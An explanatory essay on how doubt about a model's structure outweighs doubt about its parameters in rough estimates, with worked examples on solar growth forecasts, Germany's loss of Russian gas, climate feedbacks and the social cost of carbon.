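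In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost fell by 15% a year. If the errors had been independent, some of the projections should have come close by chance. Way and colleagues instead extrapolate from each technology's learning rate, and calculate that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars.

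Exponential growth always ends, but that fact alone isn't enough to predict when. Another 15 years of 30% growth would take solar capacity from 2,400 GW to about 123,000 GW, which at a capacity factor of 15% would deliver more energy than the world now uses in all forms. In Way and colleagues' fast scenario, solar power keeps growing at its recent rate for only about another decade before it slows. The table starts from 40 GW in 2010 and compares constant additions with three versions of 30% growth, two of which level off as they approach a ceiling.

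| Form of growth | 2015 (GW) | 2025 (GW) | 2040 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant additions of 17 GW a year | 125 | 295 | 550 |
| 30%, levelling off at 1,000 GW | 134 | 680 | 990 |
| 30%, levelling off at 10,000 GW | 147 | 1,710 | 9,100 |
| 30% without limit | 149 | 2,050 | 105,000 |

After five years the four results are within 20% of each other, so it would be hard to distinguish them using a few years of data on the total, but by 2040 the highest is about 190 times the lowest.

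### Parameters and structure

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, expresses this distinction by writing a model as M = (S, θ), where S is its structure and θ stands for its parameters, whose meaning depends on S. In the solar example, S is "constant additions" and θ is 17 GW a year. If S is "constant percentage growth", θ is 30%, and the 17 GW no longer appears in the formula. Draper objects that analysts often search for the structure that fits best and then calculate their uncertainty as if they had known that structure all along. The resulting range covers doubt about θ but not about S, so it is usually too narrow.

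Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, divide the sources of doubt more finely for people who advise governments. They distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters, its structure and its "context", meaning which parts of the world it should include and which question it should answer. They also grade uncertainty by depth. Uncertainty is statistical when an analyst can describe the possible errors with probabilities. She has scenario uncertainty when she can list possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. The deepest level is ignorance, only some of which she recognises. An error factor describes statistical uncertainty, and Walker and colleagues warn that considering only that level assumes the relationships in the model are reasonably good.

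In a simple model with few parameters, the main uncertainty tends to be whether the model's structure is right. A more complicated model can fit past data very well, but the data may not be enough to determine all its parameters. Most order-of-magnitude estimates use simple models, so their larger errors will probably come from what the formula omits.

How much harm can a small structural error do? Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, tested this on an imaginary pond of fast-breeding fish. The number of fish, as a fraction r of the most the pond can hold, changes each week according to a rule. The forecaster uses

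next week's r = 4r(1 − r),

while the true rule contains a small extra term. The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in their forecast for the following week. Frigg and colleagues started both from the same cloud of 1,024 possible values and ran them forward. After four weeks the two sets of probabilities still looked alike, but after eight they did not overlap at all. When the researchers repeated this from 2,048 different starting points, the forecaster's probabilities were broadly right in only about a quarter of cases. They then imagined him running a casino that offered odds based on his four-week forecasts. With £1 million to start with, most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, although the gamblers knew nothing that the forecaster didn't.

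The pond is an extreme case, because its rule is chaotic and feeds each week's error into the next. A simple calculation, such as distance times fuel per kilometre, doesn't do this. Frigg and colleagues limit their argument to nonlinear models and say they know of no rigorous proof that the probabilities must diverge in general. They also point out that some coarse predictions still hold, such as that r will stay between 0 and 1. But even for simple calculations, they make a relevant distinction between an uncertain parameter, which has some value that would make the model right, and a wrong structure, which no parameter value can correct.

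### Weighting several models

One reply is that structure can be treated as one more uncertain input. The analyst lists several models, gives each a probability, and averages their forecasts. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, recommend this for decisions about medical treatments, where several model structures are often plausible. The total variance is then

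average variance within the models + variance between the models' central estimates.

An error factor from a single model covers only the first term, the uncertainty within that model. Suppose the solar planner had given equal weight to constant additions (300 GW, with an error factor of 2) and 30% growth (2,000 GW, with an error factor of 3). On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the total variance would have come from the difference between the two models. Her combined range would have been a factor of about 6 either side of 775 GW, or 130 to 4,700 GW, which includes the actual figure.

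The method works here because her list of models included one with growth. In this calculation, the chance of more than 2,400 GW is about 39% times the weight she gives the growth model. Her answer therefore depends almost entirely on that weight, which she can't get from either model. A weight of 10% makes the chance 4%, a weight of 50% makes it 20%, and a weight of zero brings it back to 1 in 2.5 million.

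Draper tried the method on a real energy forecast. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University gathered 43 economists and energy experts to project world oil prices. They ran ten leading models under each of twelve scenarios, with different assumptions about things such as economic growth and supply. Their summary concluded that most of the uncertainty was about how fast prices would rise, not whether they would. For 1986, the ten models averaged about $39 a barrel in the main scenario, and the spread between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price that year was about $13. According to Draper, governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

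The range came from ten different models, so it already reflected some uncertainty about structure. It left out the other eleven scenarios and the error that each model would make even in the right scenario. Draper added both, using his own judgement for the size of the error. The median stayed at $39, but the 90% range widened to between $20 and $92. About 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, another 40% from differences between models, and the rest from the models' own errors.

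Draper considers this a success, since $13 was no longer out of the question and investors would have hedged more. It was an improvement, but $13 was still below the new 1st percentile of $14. Even in the scenario the Forum labelled "optimistic", the models averaged $29.

Draper also applied the method to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals failed. The coldest of the 23 earlier launches had been at 53 °F, and the forecast for launch morning was 31 °F. Draper compared six formulas for how temperature affects the seals. Five fitted the earlier flights about equally well but gave different results at 31 °F. Weighting all six widened the 90% range for the chance of damage to a seal from 50–100% to 33–100%. This time the extra uncertainty didn't change the advice, because even a 33% chance of damage was alarming.

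In both cases the trouble came from going beyond the data. *A framework for dealing with uncertainty due to model structure* (2006), written for environmental modellers, recommends using several different models whenever a forecast goes beyond the data, and then asking whether they cover the plausible possibilities. The second step is harder. Walker and colleagues note that all the proposed models may be inadequate, in which case averaging them won't help. Draper admits that his method can't protect against the totally unexpected. A forecaster could reserve some probability for "other", but wouldn't know how much to reserve or what price to attach to it.

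The forecaster also cannot include every possible model. Draper shows that even for ten yes-or-no observations, describing every possible pattern of probabilities takes 1,023 numbers, far more than ten observations could determine. Frigg and colleagues reject the whole approach, arguing that nobody can define the set of all models or find a non-arbitrary way to spread probability over it. They suggest that the forecaster offer shorter odds than his model implies, so that he never risks much on an event the model treats as nearly impossible. In their simulation, a casino stayed in business when it treated every event as at least 20% likely.

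That objection shows that weighting can't capture all structural uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a forecaster should use one model when she could use three. Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, advise basing decisions on the best estimate of real-world quantities rather than on what is optimal inside an imperfect simulation. The solar planner would then have treated the weighted range as a minimum and widened it by judgement.

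### Germany without Russian gas

Sometimes an estimator can limit the answer without choosing a model. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was buying about 55% of its natural gas from Russia, and politicians and economists argued over whether it could manage without it. *What if* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that stopping all Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3%. In slides from that April, Bachmann and colleagues said they wanted a sense of "rough magnitudes", on a scale from a dip too small to be a recession to mass unemployment. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12%. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy, and the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

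The two sides disagreed less about the amount of gas than about what firms would do without it. If a factory needs a fixed amount of gas for each unit of output, 20% less gas means 20% less output. If every industry works like that, the shortage spreads. Less gas means less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine. But if firms can burn oil instead, or import the glass, the shortage doesn't spread this way.

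Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when the proportions of the inputs are fixed and rises as users find it easier to replace one input with another. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, illustrate its effect with a standard production function. If gas falls to a fraction g of its normal supply and nothing else changes, output as a fraction of normal is

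[αg⁻ᵐ + (1 − α)]^(−1/m), with m = (1 − σ)/σ,

where α is the share of gas in the economy's spending, about 1% in Germany. For σ = 0.05, m is 19. With 20% less gas, 0.8⁻¹⁹ is about 69, so the bracket is 0.69 + 0.99 = 1.68, and 1.68 to the power −1/19 is 0.973. Output falls by 2.7%.

| Elasticity σ | Output lost with 20% less gas | Share of spending that then goes on gas | Output lost with 30% less gas |
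|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 41% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.4% |

Moll and colleagues stress the first two rows, where a very small amount of flexibility cuts the loss from 20% to 2.7%. The last column, with 30% less gas, is less reassuring. There, an elasticity of 0.05 gives a loss of 11%, close to the worst of the warnings, while 0.1 gives 2.3%. So it was not enough to show that firms could substitute a little, because the loss depended heavily on how much.

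Here, uncertainty about the model's form can be expressed as uncertainty about a parameter, σ. Fixed proportions and easy substitution look like different models, but both belong to one family, and the value of σ determines which member describes the economy. Draper recommends building such families where possible. The plausible losses in this one still ranged from 0.2% to 20%, so someone had to estimate where Germany fell within that range.

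Engineers were a poor guide, because an individual furnace may have no alternative to gas while the economy as a whole has many. Bachmann and colleagues used a model with 40 countries and 30 industries, which could represent both spreading shortages and imports. They also used a shortcut that holds approximately for a wide class of economic models. If s is the share of national spending that goes on imported gas, and the shortage raises it by Δs, then

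change in ln(national spending) ≈ (s + ½Δs) × ln g.

Anything that makes gas hard to replace, in one factory or along a supply chain, raises its price and therefore its share of spending, so the estimator doesn't need to know which mechanism is at work. With 30% less gas and a share that quadruples from 1.2% to 4.8%, the loss is (1.2% + 1.8%) × 0.36, or about 1%. Even if the share rose to 20%, which Moll and colleagues consider unreasonable, the loss would be under 4%. For a loss of 12%, Germans would have had to spend roughly 70% of their national budget on gas. The approximation is crude for changes that large, but a more exact one would hardly make a 12% loss plausible.

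The bound assumes that prices rise until supply matches demand. If a government caps the price and rations gas, factories can close while spending on gas stays low. The formula also omits a second round of damage, in which people who pay more for heating buy less of everything else, and shops and factories lay off workers. Bachmann and colleagues allowed for this by rounding their highest result up from 2.3% to 3%. Of two later studies that modelled this second round, one put the loss at under 3% and the other at up to 3.4%.

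### What happened, and what to compare it with

Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped those through its main pipeline at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than in previous years, with industry down 26% and households 17%. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20%, but the rest of industry declined only slightly. BASF made less ammonia in Germany and imported some from its plants abroad. GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022, but shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. The share of spending on gas rose to about 4%. In the production function above, that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.14 and a loss of 0.5%.

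Moll and colleagues conclude that the forecast was right, but their verdict is not independent, because Moll and Schularick helped to make the forecast. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), the economist Tarek Hassan agrees with them but adds that good policy was essential, because forecasts of this kind assume that price signals remain in place. Germany preserved them. If a household's gas price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kWh, the government paid the household a lump sum based on its past use, so it still saved 25 cents for each kWh it did not use. Under a price cap of 12 cents, the household would have had less than half the incentive to save.

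The economist Tom Krebs, whose study had produced one of the 12% warnings, disputes the verdict. He argues that GDP growth is the wrong measure because Germany would have grown strongly without the crisis. *The Energy Crisis in Germany* (Krebs, 2023) compares the year after the invasion with what Germany's main research institutes had forecast beforehand. Output was 4.3% lower than forecast, and real wages were 3.4% lower. Krebs calculates a smaller output shortfall, 2.5%, for the Covid-19 crisis in 2020.

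Krebs is right that the comparison needs a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. But his 4.3% includes every effect of the war, such as uncertainty, higher interest rates and the rise in world energy prices, while Bachmann and colleagues estimated only the effect of losing Russian energy. His figure also depends on a forecast of rapid growth that might have been wrong even without the war. The cost of losing the gas was therefore probably below 4.3%, but nobody can say by how much.

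Krebs also argues that the larger warnings described a worst case, a severe gas shortage, which Germany avoided through government decisions and luck. Russian gas kept flowing until August, and consumption then had to fall by 20% rather than 30%. Moll and colleagues reply that German gas stores were still about 65% full at the end of the winter and would have been about 25% full even if Russia had stopped deliveries in March. This estimate assumes that households and firms would have used the same amount of gas. If so, an early stop would not have caused a shortage, though a colder winter would have left less gas in storage.

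So the outcome doesn't prove the 1% figure or even the 3% figure, but it is strong evidence against the prediction of economic collapse, the fear that had shaped German policy. The calculation based on spending had given good reason to doubt a collapse before the outcome was known.

### Signs that the form matters more than the numbers

Growth is the easiest sign to check. An estimator can count how many times the quantity would double over the period at a constant percentage growth rate. After one doubling, exponential growth is only 18% ahead of a straight line that starts at the same rate. After three doublings it is 2.6 times as high, and after six about 12 times. Solar power doubled about six times between 2010 and 2025.

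Feedback is present when the answer would change one of the inputs. The estimator can test for it by assuming the answer is true and rechecking the inputs. For example, solar panels would cost less than they did in 2010 if the world had 2,000 GW of them. Turbines covering a continent would slow the wind below the speed assumed in the calculation. Warming from CO2 also has feedbacks.

Substitution matters whenever a formula contains a fixed requirement, such as a set amount of gas per tonne of glass. Calculating the result once with no substitution and once with easy substitution shows whether the decision depends on the substitution assumption. For German gas, the two results differed by a factor of 100.

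Thresholds make a formula fail suddenly. While a country has gas in storage, a shortage raises prices and people adjust. Once storage is empty, some users get no gas at any price, and a formula fitted to the earlier situation no longer applies. It is worth checking whether the plausible range of any input crosses a threshold, even if the central estimate is far from one.

The last sign is a change in what people are counting. Krebs and Moll measured different things in the same economy. MacKay's figure for British energy demand fell from 125 to 50 kWh a day largely because he switched from counting fuel to counting electricity. An error factor can't account for this kind of mismatch, but writing the full unit beside each number, including what it is relative to, will often reveal it.

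If two defensible forms of the model lead to different decisions, a revisable plan is usually better than one that depends on either form. Walker and colleagues contrast Captain Cook, who could chart his voyage years ahead, with Lewis and Clark, who crossed unexplored parts of North America knowing that they would meet forks in the route but not where. The solar planner's position was like Lewis and Clark's. By 2015 companies were installing about 50 GW a year, three times as much as in 2010, so she would have had ten years left to drop the assumption of constant additions.

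## From carbon dioxide to warming to damage

To decide how much to pay to avoid emitting a tonne of CO2, a government needs to know how much harm the tonne would do. Economists call this harm, expressed in money, the social cost of carbon. Estimating it takes three steps: how much extra heat the CO2 traps, how much the planet warms in response, and how much that warming costs people. A short hand calculation is enough for the first step. At the third, researchers who assume the same warming estimate losses that differ tenfold, mainly because they disagree about the form of the model.

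### The Earth without greenhouse gases

A planet's temperature settles at the point where it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,361 W per square metre, and the planet reflects about 30% of it. The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc but radiates from a whole sphere, which has four times the area, so the average square metre absorbs

1,361 × 70% ÷ 4 ≈ 238 W.

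A perfect radiator at T kelvin gives off 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ watts per square metre. Setting this equal to 238 watts per square metre gives a temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The actual average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. Greenhouse gases account for the 33-degree difference because they absorb much of the heat the ground radiates and send part of it back down.

Taking the fourth root makes the answer insensitive to errors in the inputs. If the Earth reflected 25% of sunlight instead of 30%, the result would be 259 kelvin, and if it reflected 35%, the result would be 250 kelvin. The estimate needs to be this accurate because the range within a factor of two of 255 kelvin runs from −146 °C to 237 °C.

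When the amount of CO2 in the air rises, the extra heat it traps is about

5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

watts per square metre. The logarithm appears partly because CO2 already absorbs almost everything at its strongest wavelengths, so more of it acts mostly at the weaker ones. A doubling traps 5.35 × ln 2 ≈ 3.7 W, which is 1.6% of 238 W. To radiate 1.6% more, the planet has to warm by a quarter of that percentage, or 0.4%. That is 1.0 °C if the starting point is 255 kelvin and 1.1 °C if it is the surface's 288. Calculations that follow the radiation through each layer of the atmosphere give about 1.2 °C. The three answers are within 20% of each other, so at this step it hardly matters which model an estimator uses.

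### Feedbacks

Warming also changes the air, ice and clouds, and these changes cause more warming or less. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Melting ice exposes darker sea and land, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, so their net effect is harder to work out. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, which cause f² more, and so on, the total is

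ΔT = ΔT₀ × (1 + f + f² + …) = ΔT₀ ÷ (1 − f),

where ΔT₀ is the 1.2 °C without feedbacks.

| Feedback f | Warming from doubled CO2 | Extra warming if f is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 0.5 | 2.4 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 0.65 | 3.4 °C | 0.6 °C |
| 0.75 | 4.8 °C | 1.2 °C |
| 0.85 | 8.0 °C | 4.0 °C |

The same error in f causes a larger error in predicted warming when f is high. Someone who estimates f at 0.65 expects 3.4 °C of warming. If f is actually 0.55, warming will be 0.8 °C less than expected, but if it is 0.75, warming will be 1.4 °C more.

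The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, concluded in 2021 that doubling CO2 would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. That range corresponds to f between about 0.5 and 0.7. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated 5 to 6 °C by hand, using measurements of infrared radiation from the Moon and allowing for extra water vapour. He later lowered this to about 4 °C. His first answer was at most twice today's best estimate, which is excellent for an order-of-magnitude estimate. But a government that relied on it would have expected far more warming than the IPCC does now.

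This is also the step where Adam Marblestone's back-of-the-envelope method stopped working. He could calculate the warming from CO2 alone, but not the response of water vapour and clouds, which he concluded takes global simulations and decades of measurement. He tried estimating a multiplier from past climate instead. Records covering tens of thousands of years suggest that the formula without feedbacks underestimates warming by a factor of about 4, which would mean about 4.5 °C for a doubling of CO2. A common rule of thumb, that 450 parts per million of CO2 leads to 2 °C, implies a factor of 2.5, and he thought a factor of 2 might fit the IPCC's figures better.

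The choice between a factor of 2 and a factor of 2.5 matters a great deal for a target of 1.5 °C. With a factor of 2.5, the CO2 in the air when Marblestone was writing was already enough to exceed the target eventually, while a factor of 2 would have let the world emit about 550 Gt more, or roughly 14 years' worth. He also warned that a tipping point, such as a sudden release of methane from thawing Arctic soil, would change the shape of the curve, so no single multiplier would be right.

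*Global Warming on the Back of an Envelope* (Waltham, 2014) gives another estimate of the warming from doubling CO2, based on the early Eocene, about 55 million years ago, when crocodiles lived in the Arctic. Fossils suggest that the tropics averaged about 29 °C and that land at 77° north averaged about 10 °C. Temperature falls from the equator roughly in proportion to the square of the sine of the latitude, which makes the global average about 22 °C, or 7 °C warmer than today. The air held about four times as much CO2, which is two doublings, so one doubling gives 3.5 °C.

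Waltham did not have to model feedbacks, because the Eocene climate already included them. But it also included changes that take thousands of years, so his figure may not apply to the coming century. Estimates of Eocene CO2 run from 500 to 2,000 parts per million, which widens his range to 2.5 to 9.5 °C. He also admits that he would have checked his work much more carefully if his answer had disagreed with the climatologists', so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

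*Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) combines the modern temperature record with relationships found in climate models and estimates climate sensitivity at 3.0 °C, with a two-in-three chance that it lies between 2.2 and 3.8 °C. Feedbacks remain uncertain, but several kinds of evidence now limit that uncertainty to less than a factor of two either way.

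### A rough social cost of carbon

A trillion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so one tonne warms it by 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C. The world produces about $110 trillion of goods and services a year. If each degree of warming reduces that by 1%, one tonne costs

4.5 × 10⁻¹³ × 1% × $110 trillion ≈ $0.50 a year.

The warming lasts for centuries, so the harm can be treated as permanent. Economists apply a discount rate to give future harm less weight than present harm. But as the economy grows, 1% of output becomes a larger sum, which offsets part of the discounting. The total is therefore the annual cost divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a 4% discount rate and 2% growth, an annual cost of $0.50 gives a total of $0.50 ÷ 2% = $25.

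| Output lost per degree | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17 | $25 | $50 |
| 3% | $50 | $75 | $150 |
| 20% | $330 | $500 | $1,000 |

The gap depends partly on a forecast of growth and partly on a judgement about how much people not yet born should count. Plausible values for the gap change the answer threefold. Economists have published estimates across the whole 20-fold range in the first column.

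### Damage to output or to growth

Suppose that extra warmth reduces a country's output by 0.3% in the first year. If the only cause is that people work more slowly in the heat, the damage is to the level of output, which will stay 0.3% below normal for as long as the warmth lasts. But if the heat also discourages investment and research, it may damage growth, lowering it from 2% a year to 1.7%. After 75 years, output will then be 20% lower than it would have been. The two kinds of damage are the same size in the first year, but by the end the second is more than 60 times as large.

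Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, trace much of the disagreement among economists to this choice. If the world does nothing to cut emissions, the estimated loss in 2099 is 2 to 3% of world output in models where warming lowers the level of output, and 20 to 30% in models where it permanently lowers growth.

Their own answer lies between the two. Countries borrow technology from one another, so their growth rates rarely differ for long, and a hot country that falls behind should eventually grow as fast as the rest again. Nath and colleagues represent this with a number between 0 and 1 for how much a country relies on foreign technology. Warming slows a country's growth permanently if the number is 0, but otherwise growth eventually recovers, and does so sooner the closer the number is to 1. Using data for 1960 to 2019, they find that an unusually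 hot year still lowers output in hot countries five years later. They project that 3.7 °C of warming would reduce world output in 2099 by 8 to 13%.

The choice matters even more for individual regions. For sub-Saharan Africa, the projected loss is 5% with level effects, 21% with Nath and colleagues' temporary slowdown and 88% with permanent growth effects. Permanent effects would also nearly double Europe's income, because cold countries would grow faster every year as they warmed. It seems unlikely that some countries would grow quickly for a century while their neighbours' economies collapsed, because technology and people would move between them. That is a good reason to doubt the most extreme projections. However, Nath and colleagues leave out tipping points, migration and coastal flooding, so the true loss could be larger than they estimate.

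Only 579 of the 14,152 estimates of the social cost of carbon in *Meta-emulation* (2025) assume growth effects. The paper finds that, after allowing for discounting and date, these average $258 per tonne of carbon higher than the others. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so the difference is $70 per tonne of CO2, and mistaking the $258 for a figure per tonne of CO2 would overstate it almost fourfold.

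### The recent high estimates

Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, reach a very high estimate without assuming permanent damage to growth. Most earlier studies compared countries and tested whether each country's economy did worse in years when it was unusually hot. To avoid mistaking the effects of a global recession for those of the weather, they removed anything that affected every country in the same year. Bilal and Känzig argue that this also removes much of the harm, because droughts and storms depend on the temperature of the whole planet, especially the oceans.

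They therefore measured how world output changed after years when the whole planet was unusually warm. Scaled up to a full degree, such a shock reduces output per person by 14% six years later (95% range 6 to 22%). A permanent rise of one degree reduces it by more than 20%, and the social cost of carbon comes to over $1,200 a tonne (95% range $399 to $2,015). When they put local temperatures into the same model, they got $149. (The rough formula above, with a gap of 2 points, gives about half of each figure.) Using global rather than local temperatures multiplied the answer by eight. Doubling or halving the planet's sensitivity to CO2, which is more than the evidence on feedbacks allows, changed it only by a factor of two.

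The high figure has some support. The result is similar in data going back to 1860 and in several shorter periods, and it holds when El Niño and volcanic eruptions are left out. But we can observe only one planet, and its natural temperature swings are far smaller than a degree. The estimate also implies that world output would be more than 20% higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. Bilal and Känzig reply that nobody noticed this loss because it built up slowly and was hidden by ordinary booms and recessions. They may be right, but such a loss would also be hard to distinguish from no loss at all.

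Another widely used high estimate had to be withdrawn. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reported in *Nature* that the world was already committed to a 19% loss of income within 26 years. They also projected a 62% loss of output by 2100 under high emissions, about three times the loss projected in similar studies. Critics traced much of this excess to faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan (Retraction Watch, 2025). Without those data, the projection was similar to earlier ones. Christof Schötz, also at the institute, objected separately that the study had understated its uncertainty, because regions with linked economies do not provide independent evidence.

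Kotz and his colleagues retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit a new version. Changes to the data and method lowered their mid-century estimate from 19% to 17% and widened its range. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revised analysis still ignores many of the links between regions. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, a network of central banks had only just updated its climate scenarios based on the paper when it was retracted.

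Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, think the problem extends beyond one bad dataset. The effect of temperature on an economy varies between places and changes as people get richer and adapt. A statistical model has to assume that some of this variation does not exist, and a few economic disasters or miracles can then determine the result. Curtin and Burgess do not deny that emissions do harm. Solomon Hsiang, one of the critics who found the Uzbek error, argues in *The Global Economic Impact of Climate Change* (2025) that the evidence as a whole, including effects on health, food and conflict, points to substantial net losses. Researchers can be confident that a loss is large without knowing whether it is 3% or 20%.

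Corrections that keep the model's form usually matter less. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner) allows for some seasons warming faster than others, which adds about 16% to the projected damage.

### What 147 studies add up to

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The median was $39 a tonne, but a few extremely high estimates raised the mean to $132. Many of the estimates left out whole categories of harm. Nordqvist (2026), in *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*, reports on a study of one category that models often omit, the work lost when people are too hot. The study's estimate for this harm alone, $41 a tonne, is higher than the median estimate of the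 total social cost.

Moore and colleagues then surveyed the researchers who had produced these estimates. They invited 176 and received 68 responses, 48 of them complete. On average, the 48 who completed the survey thought that the published estimates had a mean of $60 and that the right figure was $142. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap to the structure of the models and the rest to parameters such as the discount rate. More than four-fifths of them considered the published estimates too low, although the actual mean was more than twice what they thought.

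The final step was to reweight the published estimates so that their mix of model structures and discount rates matched what experts recommended. This is like weighting several models for oil prices or solar power. The reweighted estimates had a median of $185, a mean of $283 and a 5 to 95% range of $32 to $874.

Several structural choices move an estimate a lot:

- Giving more weight to losses suffered by poor people more than doubles it on average.
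- Lasting damage to the economy, a better model of the Earth's climate, tipping points, or an assumption that money can't fully replace lost nature each add about 50%.
- Allowing for the chance to learn more and adjust policy later tends to lower it.

Discount rates explain 25% of the variation between studies that Moore and colleagues could account for, and the choice of model, together with doubt about which model is right, explains 24%. Lasting damage to growth comes next, at 13%. Weighting losses by income has a large effect but explains only 3%, because few studies do it. When Moore and colleagues changed only the model's structure, from a standard older model to one with all nine of the features they examined, the mean rose from $186 to $367.

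The reweighting can't include a combination of features that nobody has modelled. The result also depends on how the models are combined. A second method, which adjusted estimates by the average effect of each feature, gave a mean of $633 instead of $283. Moore and colleagues prefer the reweighting because the second method handles uncertain inputs and interactions between features less well.

### When the extreme cases dominate

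A range of $32 to $874 leaves out the most extreme 10% of cases, which may matter more than the rest. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about a model's structure makes catastrophes more likely than a standard calculation suggests. An analyst has to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data and might underestimate it. Allowing for that possibility gives a distribution with "fat" tails, in which the chance of an extreme outcome falls much more slowly than in the bell curve the analyst could use if the spread were known exactly.

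Whether the extremes dominate the expected loss then depends on how quickly probability falls as damage grows. If losses ten times as large are a hundred times less likely, each tenfold step contributes a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total approaches a limit. If they are only ten times less likely, every step contributes the same amount and the total grows without limit. If they are five times less likely, each step contributes twice as much as the one before. Weitzman proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss is infinite. He called this the dismal theorem, because an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits doesn't work with an infinite cost.

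The feedback formula has the same problem. Suppose an analyst describes f with a bell curve centred on 0.65. However narrow the curve is, it is still above zero at f = 1, where the formula gives infinite warming, so the average of ΔT₀ ÷ (1 − f) over values of f below 1 is infinite. A real planet can't warm infinitely. The formula gives this result because it assumes that feedbacks stay the same however hot the planet gets. But the formula fails only at the temperatures for which there is least evidence, so it is hard to know what should replace it.

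William Nordhaus, who built one of the first models of the climate and the economy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of distribution is important, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty don't meet. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) said these conditions were particular assumptions about the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite if the distribution doesn't have fat tails or if there is a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be.

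Capping the worst loss makes the expected loss finite, but the result may then depend mostly on the cap, which is a guess. Weitzman did not insist that the expected loss was infinite. Defending his approach, he wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details (Weitzman, 2011).

In *Testing the dismal theorem*, David Anthoff and Richard Tol looked for such tails in estimates of the social cost of carbon. They report that results from two leading models did not support the theorem, while those from a third did at low discount rates. Published estimates as a group gave it qualified support. Moore and colleagues found that their own collection had a finite mean but an infinite variance, so adding one extreme study could shift the average considerably. These tests cover only what economists have published, so they would miss a catastrophe that nobody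 has modelled. Even in the reweighted estimates, the top 5% of cases would supply about a quarter of the mean if the distribution were lognormal.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more broadly in 2013 that modellers could get almost any social cost of carbon by choosing the discount rate, that they had essentially made up the formulas linking temperature to damage, and that the models were no use for assessing catastrophes. He thought their precision was an illusion and that it would be more honest to make rough, openly subjective estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Economists have since estimated damage from data, which partly answers his criticism, but the tenfold differences between their estimates support his view that a single precise figure is misleading.

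### Which cuts in emissions are worth their cost

Cutting a tonne of emissions is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it avoids. Adjusting Moore and colleagues' figures from 2020 dollars for roughly 25% inflation gives a range of about $40 to $1,100 and a median of about $230, so the error factor is about 5. The table compares both ends of the range with some actual and proposed costs, assuming a lognormal distribution.

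| Cost per tonne | Example | If the harm is $40 | If the harm is $1,100 | Chance that it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $0 | A phone charger whose savings exceed its extra price | Passes | Passes | Near certain |
| $10 | The lowest price Nielsen considered for direct air capture | Passes | Passes | Over 99% |
| $80 | An average decarbonisation measure, as cited by Bilal and Känzig | Fails | Passes | About 85% |
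| $120 to $300 | Carbon Engineering's estimate for direct air capture | Fails | Passes | 75% to 39% |
| $820 to $1,500 | Recent prices for direct air capture | Fails | Passes only at the lower price | 10% to 3% |

A measure that costs less than about $40 a tonne passes at both ends of the range, and one that costs more than $1,100 fails at both. The margin rule can't settle the cases in between, which include most of the measures that governments argue about.

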